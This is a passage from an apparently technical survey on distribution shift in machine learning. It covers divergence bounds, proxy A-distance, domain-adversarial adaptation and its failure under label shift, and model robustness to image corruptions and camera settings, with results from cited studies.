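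The gap between the guarantee and the loss can be wide because the divergence is computed from the worst pair of classifiers in H, while an engineer deploys only one. The size of λ is also unknown without target labels. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, the earlier paper that introduced the approach, acknowledges that one can construct problems where a classifier fits the source well but no classifier fits both source and target. It assumes that such cases do not occur in realistic problems if H is rich enough, but the changed annotators and altered disease definitions in medical data are reasons to doubt this.

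The divergence also depends on the choice of H. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the distance between any two datasets is zero if H contains only "always yes" and "always no", while only identical distributions have distance zero if H contains every possible classifier. Two teams that use different kinds of model can therefore measure different distances between the same two hospitals, and perhaps rank several hospitals differently. A ranking by distance thus depends on the class of models, much as a measured ranking depends on one model.

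### Measuring the distance with a classifier

In practice people usually compute a simpler relative of the divergence, the proxy A-distance. They mix equal numbers of source and target inputs, label each with its origin, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Let a be the share of source inputs that this classifier calls "target", and b the share of target inputs that it calls "target". Its error is

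e = ½ [a + (1 − b)], so b − a = 1 − 2e.

The A-distance is twice the largest difference b − a that any classifier in the chosen set can reach, which gives

distance = 2(1 − 2e).

A classifier that can only guess has an error of e = 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.25 gives a distance of 1, and a perfect classifier gives 2.

The distance is called a "proxy" because finding the linear classifier with the smallest error is computationally intractable in general. Ben-David and colleagues instead minimised a smooth substitute for the error, and they warn that the result no longer gives a valid bound. This is because a classifier worse than the best one has a larger e and so understates the distance. The theorem also requires a classifier that can pick out the regions where two members of H disagree, which takes a richer set than H.

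The distance's ceiling of 2 causes more trouble for ranking. Once a classifier separates two datasets perfectly, the distance cannot grow, even if the target shifts further. In a comparison of two hospitals, accuracies like those Grisi and colleagues found for pathology models would give distances between 1.64 and 2, a narrow range in which to rank shifts.

### Distance 0 with total failure, distance 2 with no loss

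An invented example shows that the loss can be high even when the distance is 0. Two hospitals have the same patients and the same scanners, but one records a tumour as 1 and the other records it as 0. The images have identical distributions, so no classifier can tell which hospital an image came from, and the distance is 0. A model that is perfect at the first hospital is still wrong about every patient at the second. The bound holds because any classifier is wrong about each image at exactly one of the hospitals, which makes λ equal to 1. λ therefore accounts for the whole error at the second hospital, and nobody can measure it from images alone.

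In the second case, the new scanner prints a small watermark in the corner of each image and changes nothing else. A classifier can tell the two datasets apart from the corner alone, so the distance is 2. A tumour model that ignores the corner gives the same answers as before, so its error does not change. If the set H includes classifiers sensitive to the corner, half the divergence can reach 1, and the bound then allows any target error.

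Whether a watermark is harmless depends on the model. Of the two COVID-19 detectors, only the weak one relied on such marks, but a distance computed from the images would be the same for both.

### How closely distances follow measured losses

Real shifts are seldom this extreme, so it is worth asking how often a distance is informative anyway. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial corruptions at five strengths. They trained a network on the clean photographs and compared its internal features on clean and corrupted images. One of their measures was the Fréchet distance, which summarises each set of features by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

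d² = |μ_S − μ_T|² + tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½).

The distance rose only 0.3% between two test sets, from 223.36 to 224.04, while accuracy fell from 61.06% to 46.99%. A second measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, rose from 87.63 to 88.35 while accuracy fell from 66.53% to 47.73%.

Xie and colleagues suggest that a classifier may be insensitive to the features that moved. For example, suppose the last layer chooses between two classes by the sign of a score w·z, where z is the feature vector, and a shift adds the same vector Δ to every z. The shift adds |Δ|² to the squared Fréchet distance whatever its direction, but it changes each score by w·Δ. No predictions change if Δ is perpendicular to w, while many may change if Δ points along w.

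These pairs of test sets were chosen to make a point, so distance and accuracy could still be correlated overall. But the pairs do show that accuracy can differ by 14 to 19 points when the distances are nearly equal.

*Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) reports more favourable results. It compares 12 distances across 130 transfers between kinds of English text, such as emails, news and product reviews, by correlating each distance with the drop in performance of DistilBERT, a small language model. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, finding names, and judging whether a review is positive.

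| Distance | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Jensen–Shannon, on word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi, on word frequencies | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (one version) | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| Cosine | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

Most of the distances carry some information, and the proxy A-distance is fairly consistent. But a different measure ranked first on each task, and users can't know which to pick before measuring any losses. If the values are treated as linear correlations, even the best leave between half and three quarters of the variation unexplained. Kashyap and colleagues also found that the datasets barely formed separate clusters and that many texts were as close to another dataset as to their own, so a single distance between two datasets averages over a mixture of texts.

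*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) found weaker correlations in a larger study, which covered seven language tasks, 21 models and more than 14,000 shifts. The study used the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it had done well in the earlier comparison. The table gives the average Spearman correlations for fine-tuned models, which are language models trained further on the source data.

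| Task | Average loss (points) | Divergence and transfer loss | Difficulty gap and transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment towards particular aspects | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Natural language inference | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.86 |
| Question generation | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Summarisation | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
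| Title generation | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.96 |

The last column concerns how hard each dataset is in itself. In an example that Calderon and colleagues give, a model scores 90 on its own source and 75 on a target, a transfer loss of 15 points. A model trained on the target's own data would score only 80 there. So 10 of the 15 points reflect a harder target, and 5 come from training on the wrong data. In general,

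transfer loss = (source score − score of a model trained on the target) + (score of a model trained on the target − transferred score).

The first bracket is the difficulty gap. Because it is part of the transfer loss, some correlation between the two is expected from arithmetic alone. But the values for the last four tasks mean that the losses were ranked almost entirely by how hard the targets were.

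The divergence predicted the second bracket better, with correlations of 0.73 for the sentiment of reviews and 0.54 for sentiment towards aspects, but the correlations for the other tasks were only between 0.02 and 0.38. Calderon and colleagues observe that the divergence tends to work better where losses are larger. This makes sense for question generation, where an average loss of 0.17 points leaves little to predict. It does not explain natural language inference, where the correlation was 0.02 even though the average loss was larger than in four other tasks. For large language models that only saw a few source examples in the prompt, the divergence's correlations with the transfer loss ranged from −0.04 to 0.20.

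A ranking of shifts by difficulty may carry over from one model to another merely because some targets are hard for every model, including one trained on them. Koh and colleagues checked for this by moving a slide from the fifth hospital into the training set. Comparing transfer losses alone cannot reveal it. Later methods estimate the loss from the model's confidence, or from the agreement between several models, instead of from the distance between datasets.

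### Adaptation by making the datasets look alike

Engineers can use the bound to try to reduce the loss as well as predict it. The target data are fixed, but engineers can change the features that the model extracts from them. If the source and target features have the same distribution, the divergence between them is zero, and the target error should fall as long as the source error stays low.

The domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, is a standard method of this kind. It has a feature extractor g that turns an input X into features Z, a classifier h that predicts the label from Z, and a discriminator that guesses from Z whether the input came from the source or the target. In each training step, the network receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. The classifier and the extractor change so as to reduce the label error on the source. The discriminator changes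 so as to guess the origin better, while the extractor also changes in the opposite direction, so as to make the discriminator worse. In effect, g and h minimise

L_label(source) − μ L_domain,

where L_domain is the discriminator's error and the weight μ sets the importance of alignment. If training succeeds, the discriminator can only guess, so the proxy A-distance between the features is close to 0.

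This procedure lowers the first two terms of the bound but does not limit λ. Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which an increase in λ cancels the entire gain. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below it. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 above it. Before any adaptation, a rule that assigns label 1 between −½ and 1½ and label 0 elsewhere classifies every example in both datasets correctly.

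Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so they are perfectly aligned. But the positive cases are in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. At every point, any classifier is right for one dataset and wrong for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1, and λ rises from 0 to 1. For example, a classifier with 2% error on the source has 98% error on the target. The alignment has turned a covariate shift into a concept shift.

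Another perfect alignment works. If the extractor maps each target input x to 2 − x, the target again fills the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and its positive cases now lie in the upper half, as they do in the source. Both alignments have the same source error and a distance of zero, so only target labels can show which one is right.

### When the label frequencies differ

In that example the two datasets have equal shares of positive cases. When the shares differ, matching the feature distributions forces a classifier to make errors on at least one dataset, whatever alignment is chosen. If the features have the same distribution in both datasets, so do the classifier's predictions. Suppose half of the source patients have a tumour and a tenth of the target patients do. The classifier flags the same share p of patients at both hospitals. Its error is then at least |0.5 − p| on the source and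 at least |0.1 − p| on the target, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the alignment may be imperfect:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²,

provided the labels differ more than the features. Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and each term compares source with target. For the two hospitals with perfect alignment, this gives a minimum total error of only 7%, so the formula is far from tight. It is also zero in the interval example, where the errors in fact add up to 1. Its value lies in its reach, since it covers every method that feeds aligned features to a shared classifier, including methods that use separate extractors for source and target.

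When only the prevalence of a disease changes, an unadapted model that misclassifies 5% of the sick and 5% of the healthy still has 5% error at the new hospital. If an engineer perfectly aligns the features and keeps the source error at 5%, the target error is at least 35%. This is called negative transfer, where adaptation makes the model worse on the target. The correct remedy would have been to adjust the odds for the new prevalence, which works whenever the change in prevalence is known.

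Zhao and colleagues tested for the effect by training a DANN on three digit datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose digit frequencies differ. In all four transfers, accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. This fits the theory, but ordinary overfitting could produce a similar curve, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

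*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ. It proposes matching the features within each class and letting the class frequencies vary. In the interval example, mapping x to 2 − x satisfies that condition, but subtracting 1 does not. But checking the condition directly requires target labels, which adaptation was supposed to make unnecessary.

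### Lost information and blind tuning

The easiest way to make two datasets indistinguishable is to discard information. An extractor that maps every image to the same constant reduces the distance to 0, but its output can't be used for diagnosis. Ben-David and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect when they trained a part-of-speech tagger on financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared the original three million features with two ways of compressing them to 200. These were a random projection and structural correspondence learning, which represents words by how often they occur with features that are frequent in both kinds of text.

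| Features | Training loss on the source | Proxy A-distance | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The distance between the two datasets is almost the same in both compressed versions, yet one version has well over twice the error of the other. The random projection also did far worse than the original features, although it cut the distance by a factor of eight.

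In this case an engineer would have seen the problem in the high training loss, but alignment can also discard needed information without raising that loss. Suppose both the colour of a cell and the shape of its nucleus reveal a tumour at the source hospital, but only the shape does at the target. If nuclear shapes are distributed differently at the two hospitals, alignment may remove the shape and keep the colour. The source error then stays low even though the model has lost the information it needs at the target.

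This also makes adaptation hard to tune. The natural way to choose the weight μ, the length of training and the size of the discriminator is to try several settings and keep the one that is most accurate on the target, but measuring that accuracy requires target labels. In the digit experiments, choosing by source accuracy would have favoured training well past the point where target accuracy peaked. Kashyap and colleagues note that most methods need a careful balance between several training objectives, and that training can become unstable when the discriminator gets too good. A method may therefore perform better in a published study, where researchers could check the target labels, than in a hospital that has none.

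A few target labels help, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. An accuracy near 80% measured on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 points. The labels can also be used for training. Ben-David and colleagues analyse learners that minimise a weighted sum of target and source error, α ε_T + (1 − α) ε_S, and show that it differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ). The larger the distance between the datasets, the more weight the scarce target labels should get, so the distance can help set α without having to rank shifts by difficulty. On product reviews, intermediate values of α worked better than using either dataset alone or weighting all examples equally.

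### Shifts that fall on what is easy to learn

A single distance treats every difference between the datasets alike. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, ask instead which variable has shifted and how well the model has learned its effect. They consider an outcome that depends on two inputs, U and V, through a sum:

E[outcome | U, V] = f(U) + g(V).

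The function f comes from a simple class, such as straight lines, and g comes from a richer one. For a steel slab, U might be the thickness, which has a nearly linear effect on some property, and V might be the chemical composition, which has a complicated effect. The theorem assumes a covariate shift.

Let ν_UV be the largest factor by which any combination of U and V becomes more common in the target, and ν_V the same factor for V alone. The textbook bound on the target error is ν_UV times the source error. Simchowitz and colleagues replace it with

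target error ≤ 2 (ν_UV × source error in f + ν_V × total source error).

Errors here are squared errors beyond the unavoidable noise, and the error in f excludes any part that g can compensate for. Suppose the total source error is 0.010 and the error in f is 0.0005. Suppose also that some combinations of thickness and composition become 50 times as common, but no composition becomes more than twice as common. The textbook bound is then 0.50, and the new one is 2(0.025 + 0.020) = 0.09. If the composition itself shifts by a factor of 50, the new bound rises to 1.05 and is useless.

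The main theorem shows that the error in f is small when f is simple. The difficulty of learning g affects the estimate of f only weakly, even though the model fits both at once and U and V may be correlated. This is because the error rate for learning g enters the estimate of f roughly as its square. A shift in U therefore multiplies a much smaller error than a shift in V does.

This suggests ranking causes by how hard their effects are to learn, which an engineer could estimate from source data before seeing any target data. Physical size would matter less, so a large change of thickness could do less harm than a modest change of alloy. The order would also depend on the learner, because an effect that is simple for one class of models may be complex for another, and more training data can shrink the difference.

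Simchowitz and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks. They call one feature simpler than another if a model makes smaller errors on a comparable prediction task for it when the data has not shifted. In photographs of faces, baldness was simpler than big lips. Changing the share of bald people did less harm than changing the share of people with big lips to networks that had to report whether a face had either feature, or exactly one of them. In a simulation of a robot arm pushing an object, the object's mass was simpler than the damping of the arm's joints, and widening the spread of masses reduced the success rate less than widening the spread of damping did.

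The results agree with the prediction, but some of the comparisons are loose. Mass and damping have different units, so the order could depend on how far the experimenters widened the range of each. In a test with birds photographed against land or water, the simple feature was the background and the complex one was the type of bird. The type of bird is also the label, so changing the share of each type is a label shift, which the theorem does not cover.

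The theorem also requires ν_UV to be finite, which means that the target contains no combination of inputs that was absent from the source. Simchowitz and colleagues can relax this condition in special cases. If f is linear, for example, the guarantee can still hold for a slab slightly thicker than any in training. The COVID-19 detector, by contrast, used the marks of an image collection as a shortcut. Those marks are very easy to learn, so a ranking by simplicity would place a change in them among the mildest shifts. But in the training data they never appeared without the disease, so ν_UV is infinite for images that have one without the other, and the detector failed on nearly all of them.

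## Image recognition under changes of light, weather and camera

Photographs are well suited to studying distribution shifts by cause because engineers understand each step between the scene and the stored file. An experimenter can change one step while the objects in the scene stay the same. Researchers have done this by editing finished images and by retaking the photographs with a real camera. A change that makes a network more robust on one kind of test does not always do so on the other.

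### From the scene to the file

Light from the sun or a lamp reflects off an object and travels through the air to the camera. A lens focuses it on a sensor, which turns it into an electrical signal. Software in the camera then reduces noise, adjusts the colours and stores the result as a file. The table lists changes that can occur at each step, with the closest simulated versions in ImageNet-C, a set of digitally corrupted photographs that was long the standard test of robustness.

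| Step | Change in the world | Effect on the image | Imitation in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Dusk falls, or someone switches off a lamp | Darkness, other colours and shadows | Brightness, contrast |
| Geometry | The object or the camera moves | Another viewpoint, size or position | Elastic stretching, only loosely |
| Air and weather | Fog or snow | Parts of the scene disappear | Fog, snow |
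| Lens | The focus is wrong, or ice covers the glass | Blur, obstruction | Defocus blur, glass blur, frost |
| Sensor | The exposure is short, or the camera moves during it | Noise, smearing | Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur |
| Processing and storage | Stronger compression, lower resolution, faulty bits | Blocks, stray pixels | JPEG compression, pixelation, impulse noise |

Changes in the lens, the sensor and the processing are acquisition shifts in the classification by Castro and colleagues. A new viewpoint is closer to a population shift, because the scene differs. All of these are covariate shifts as long as the object remains recognisable.

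### What a severity level measures

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, made by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The paper sorts the corruptions into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. Networks were supposed to be trained on other images, with the corruptions used only for testing.

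The benchmark's main score does not rank the corruptions by difficulty. For a corruption c, it adds up a network's error rates E over the five severity levels s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = Σ_s E_{s,c}(network) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet).

Suppose AlexNet's average error is 80% in fog and 40% under altered brightness, while a newer network's errors are 60% and 30%. Dividing the newer network's error by AlexNet's gives a score of 75% for both corruptions, although fog causes twice as many errors. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 89% on glass blur and 57% on brightness, which shows only that it reduced AlexNet's error by a larger proportion on brightness.

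The score also mixes robustness with general accuracy. Averaged over all corruptions, it fell from 100% for AlexNet to 76.7% for ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative transfer loss by subtracting each network's clean error first. On this measure, robustness appeared to decline slightly from AlexNet to ResNet.

A severity level is a setting in the program that adds the corruption to an image, such as the amount of noise. Higher levels of one corruption usually do more harm, but the levels of different corruptions are not measured in a common unit. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a network that learned from images and their captions, and found that its accuracy dropped visibly starting at level 3 for Gaussian noise and level 4 for shot noise. Only these two corruptions had a consistent effect across several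 networks. The test omitted level 5 because the corruption often hid the object, and errors on hidden objects are weak evidence about the network.

Simulated weather also only roughly resembles real weather. Hendrycks and Dietterich simulated fog with a computer-generated cloudy pattern, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The losses on ImageNet-C are therefore weak evidence about whether fog, snow or darkness is worst for a driverless car.

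Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, asked whether simulated corruptions predict the effect of natural shifts. They trained over 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of source and target datasets. Accuracy on corrupted images behaved much like ordinary accuracy on the source dataset and added little information about accuracy on the target. It was more informative for networks trained on artificial images, such as sketches, and tested on real ones.

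### Newer models and unfamiliar distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests most modern models on anything unfamiliar. These models train on web images, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Modern models lost little accuracy on ImageNet-C as severity rose, and their scores had levelled off. The corruptions are physically the same as in 2019, but the training data now includes them.

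Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that rarely appear on the web. They rebuilt images as mosaics of other pictures, broke them into bent vertical lines, shifted strips of them as in a digital glitch, changed the brightness in a checkerboard pattern, and covered them with geometric shapes or with small patches of other photographs ("stickers"). Models and 19 people sorted the distorted images into 16 broad classes, so random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

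Each distortion has five levels. The table gives the accuracy of a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 89.0% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| Vertical lines | 79.9% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 95.9% | 86.2% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| Checkerboard | 99.7% | 98.4% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 56.6% |

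Within each row, accuracy falls as the level rises, except at the end of the mosaic row, where it is already close to chance. This is partly by design, because Li and colleagues chose the levels so that accuracy would decline gradually. The drops are still far from equal, as the checkerboard lowered accuracy by 9 points over the first four levels and by another 34 at the fifth. Which row is harder depends on the level, as in the invented example of the camera and the brightness. Vertical lines are harder than the mosaic at levels 1 and 2 but easier at levels 3 to 5.

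Li and colleagues also trained this model on the distortions, which shows how much of each loss came from unfamiliarity. The model's accuracy was 99.8% on undistorted images. Without training on the distortions, it averaged 45.2% on mosaics and 51.2% on vertical lines, losses of 54.6 and 48.6 points. Training raised these averages to 80.6% and 93.6%, recovering 35.4 and 42.4 points. Mosaics were therefore harder overall, but unfamiliarity accounted for more of the loss on vertical lines. Much of the remaining difficulty with mosaics probably comes from detail that the distortion destroys.

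### Whether different models agree on the order

The next table compares accuracy averaged over all five levels. The transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, were first trained on two billion web images. DenseNet, an older convolutional network, was trained only on ImageNet.

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitch | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, web images | 45.2% | 51.2% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
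| ConvNeXt, web images | 53.0% | 53.4% | 71.8% | 77.4% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 28.6% | 26.2% | 13.2% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 7.2% |
| People, average | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

The Spearman correlation between the difficulty orders for the transformer and ConvNeXt is 0.83, although their architectures differ. It is only 0.31 between ConvNeXt and DenseNet, which are both convolutional, and 0.03 between the transformer and DenseNet. The glitch distortion was among the easier ones for the transformer and ConvNeXt, which were both trained on web data, but the second hardest for DenseNet. These results suggest that training matters more than architecture, but DenseNet is also older and smaller, and the comparison covers only six distortions. Three of ConvNeXt's accuracies are within 1.2 points of one another, so their order could easily change.

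Human performance is also an imperfect guide to which distortions are hard for models. The glitch was easiest for people, while the checkerboard was easiest for both web-trained models. The transformer classified checkerboard images correctly 88% of the time, against 53% for the average person, so a person ranking the distortions by eye would have overestimated the checkerboard's difficulty for the transformer.

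*DINOv3* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by testing two large ConvNeXt networks with the same architecture. One learned from labelled photographs, and the other learned to reproduce the outputs of a much larger network that had trained without labels. The test raised the input resolution from 256 to 512 pixels on each side.

| Test images | Trained with labels | Trained to imitate the larger network |
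|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 89.6% → 88.1% | 88.9% → 89.4% |
| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | 58.4% → 46.6% | 81.3% → 82.4% |
| ObjectNet, everyday objects in unusual poses | 55.0% → 47.7% | 59.3% → 65.2% |

Raising the resolution harmed one version and helped the other on all three test sets. The next smaller size of ConvNeXt showed the same pattern. A list of difficult changes based on the first version would have included higher resolution, which would have been wrong for the second.

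### Two thousand images and a real camera

Editing a finished image cannot reproduce everything a camera does, because the sensor may never have recorded the necessary detail. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues therefore built a dark room with a large screen, two ceiling lamps and a camera under computer control. They showed 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes on the screen and photographed them again under varied conditions. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images.

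They varied the lamps, which were either on or off, and three camera settings:

- ISO is the sensor's sensitivity. A higher value brightens the image but may add noise.
- Shutter speed sets how long light reaches the sensor. A slow shutter brightens the image and blurs anything that moves.
- Aperture is the size of the lens opening. A larger opening lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus.

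Baek and colleagues used half of the source images for testing. They photographed each one with 27 manual combinations of settings, and also five times with auto exposure, where the camera picks the settings. They took this full set of photographs with the lamps on and again with the lamps off. The table shows the accuracy of five models. The last column gives each model's accuracy at its best manual setting, which the experimenters could identify only because they had the labels.

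| Model | Original images | Auto exposure | Average manual setting | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50 lost 54 points with auto exposure and 6 with the best setting. Even the ranking of conditions by difficulty depends on the model. Auto exposure was worse than the average manual setting for the first three models but better for the last two, which were trained on far more images.

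Switching the lamps on or off affected accuracy less than changing the camera settings. With auto exposure, accuracy differed by 2.4 to 4.4 points between lamps on and lamps off across four models. The largest such difference at any manual setting was 18.2 points. With the lamps on, ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 4.5% at the worst camera settings to 79.0% at the best.

That order may not hold outside this room. A screen gives off its own light, so the lamps had little effect on the image. The camera settings, however, varied widely. The slowest shutter speed let in 250 times as much light as the fastest, the highest ISO was 64 times the lowest, and the widest aperture let in about ten times as much light as the narrowest.

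Shutter speed, ISO and aperture can't each be assigned a single loss of accuracy, because they compensate for one another. A faster shutter darkens an image, but a higher ISO can brighten it again, so the loss from a faster shutter depends on the ISO and the aperture. Moving a setting in one direction also doesn't always make recognition harder. Too little light and too much light both ruin an image, so accuracy can rise and then fall as the shutter slows.

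### Training on edited images did not cover the new photographs

Data augmentation alters training images so that a network learns from more varied examples. Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with several kinds of augmentation and measured its accuracy on ordinary images, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES. The first row of the table shows results for training with only cropping, resizing and flipping. The advanced methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, combine or generate more drastic digital changes.

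| Training images | Ordinary | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With basic colour changes as well | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With basic and advanced digital changes | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by camera photographs, no digital changes | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half replaced, with all digital changes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

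The advanced methods raised accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lowered it by 1.3 points on ImageNet-ES. Someone who chose a training method by its ImageNet-C results would have picked one that did not help with the real camera. Training with photographs from the room raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points, although their source images and most of their camera settings differed from the test's.

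Although most of the evidence is against digital augmentation, one result may support it. Another ResNet-50, trained with the same two advanced methods, scored 61.4% on the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for the plain version. But Baek and colleagues list this model as also having a larger pre-training dataset, so the augmentation may not explain the higher score.

### Adjusting the camera to the model

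If the best setting recovers most of the loss, engineers could control the camera and leave the model unchanged. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, developed a method called Lens that does this without labels. The camera photographs the scene with several settings, the model classifies each photograph, and Lens keeps the one for which the model reports the highest confidence. In symbols, it chooses the setting

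p̂ = argmax_p max_c P_model(c | x_p),

where x_p is the photograph taken with setting p and c runs over the classes.

For a second test, they printed the 1,000 test images on matt banners, which give off no light, unlike a screen, and photographed them under six lighting arrangements. They left out complete darkness because it produced black images. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 models, which was 90.7% on the original images.

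| How the setting was chosen | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| At random | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| One setting for all models and scenes, chosen with the labels | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each image and model, chosen with the labels | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens was about 26 points more accurate than auto exposure in both tests. This recovered more than four fifths of the accuracy lost on the screen but less than half of that lost on the prints. On the prints, Lens was only 1.5 points better than a single fixed setting, though finding that setting required labels. The accuracy in the last row is higher than on the original screen images partly because an image counts as correct if the model is right in any of 27 attempts.

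The gap between the last two rows has another cause, which is that Lens keeps a bad photograph when the model is confident but wrong. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for a better measure of quality. Human judgement would not be a good substitute, because some of the photographs that models classified best looked far too dark or too bright to people.

The effect of a single setting also depends heavily on the scene. When Lens could choose only among six settings with the fastest shutter, 1/1000 of a second, ResNet-18 reached 71.2% on the screen and 2.1% on the prints. With six settings drawn at random from all 27, it reached 73.4% and 26.9%. Restricting Lens to the fast shutter therefore lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on the glowing screen and 24.8 points on paper. A ranking of shutter speeds measured on one would not hold for the other, even with the same network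 and camera.

Adapting the model was less successful. The researchers tried three methods that use unlabelled target images to update the averages and spreads a network uses to rescale its internal signals. On auto-exposure photographs of the screen, these methods lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%, another case of negative transfer. On the prints, they raised it from 13.1% to between 15.8% and 20.0%.

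Both datasets contain photographs of flat pictures. Solid objects cast shadows and reflect light differently from each side, so the losses could differ for a robot or a surveillance camera.

### Classifying by pattern instead of cause

Light, weather and shutter speed are causes. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, classify shifts by the pattern they leave in the training data. They describe each image x by attributes y¹, …, yᴷ, such as the kind of animal and the ground it stands on, and write

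P(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = P(y¹, …, yᴷ) P(x | y¹, …, yᴷ).

They assume that only the first factor changes, so a wolf on snow looks the same in source and target but may be more or less common. Snow can then cause any of their three types of shift:

- Spurious correlation: in training, wolves nearly always stand on snow and dogs on grass, while in the target either animal may stand on either.
- Low-data drift: snow is rare in training and common in the target.
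- Unseen data shift: snow never appears in training, though at least two other kinds of ground do.

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets to find out which methods handle each type of shift best. For spurious correlations, the most consistent method was to use a network to generate versions of the training images with other values of the attribute, such as the same shape in another colour. For low-data drift, pre-training on ImageNet worked best. Pre-training was also among the best methods for unseen data overall, but augmentation or DANN did better on the slides from the five hospitals.

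The best method therefore depends on both the type of shift and the dataset. Random colour changes were essential on two sets of simple images but harmful on the hospital slides. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

The type of shift does not determine its difficulty either. In one dataset of simple drawings, every method recognised colours perfectly on shapes missing from training, but the methods did not perfectly recognise shapes in colours missing from training. Both tests are unseen data shifts on the same drawings.

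Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, use two types and give each a size. They consider features z that do not determine the label, such as the background. Let p and q be the source and target distributions, S the features that occur in only one of them, and T the features that occur in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

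Suppose each dataset is half cows and half sheep. In the source, 80% of the photographs show grass and 20% snow. In the target, half show grass and half sand. Snow and sand each occur in only one dataset, so the diversity shift is ½(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.35. If cows make up 60% of the animals on grass in the source and 20% in the target, the correlation shift is ½ × √(0.8 × 0.5) × (0.4 + 0.4) ≈ 0.25.

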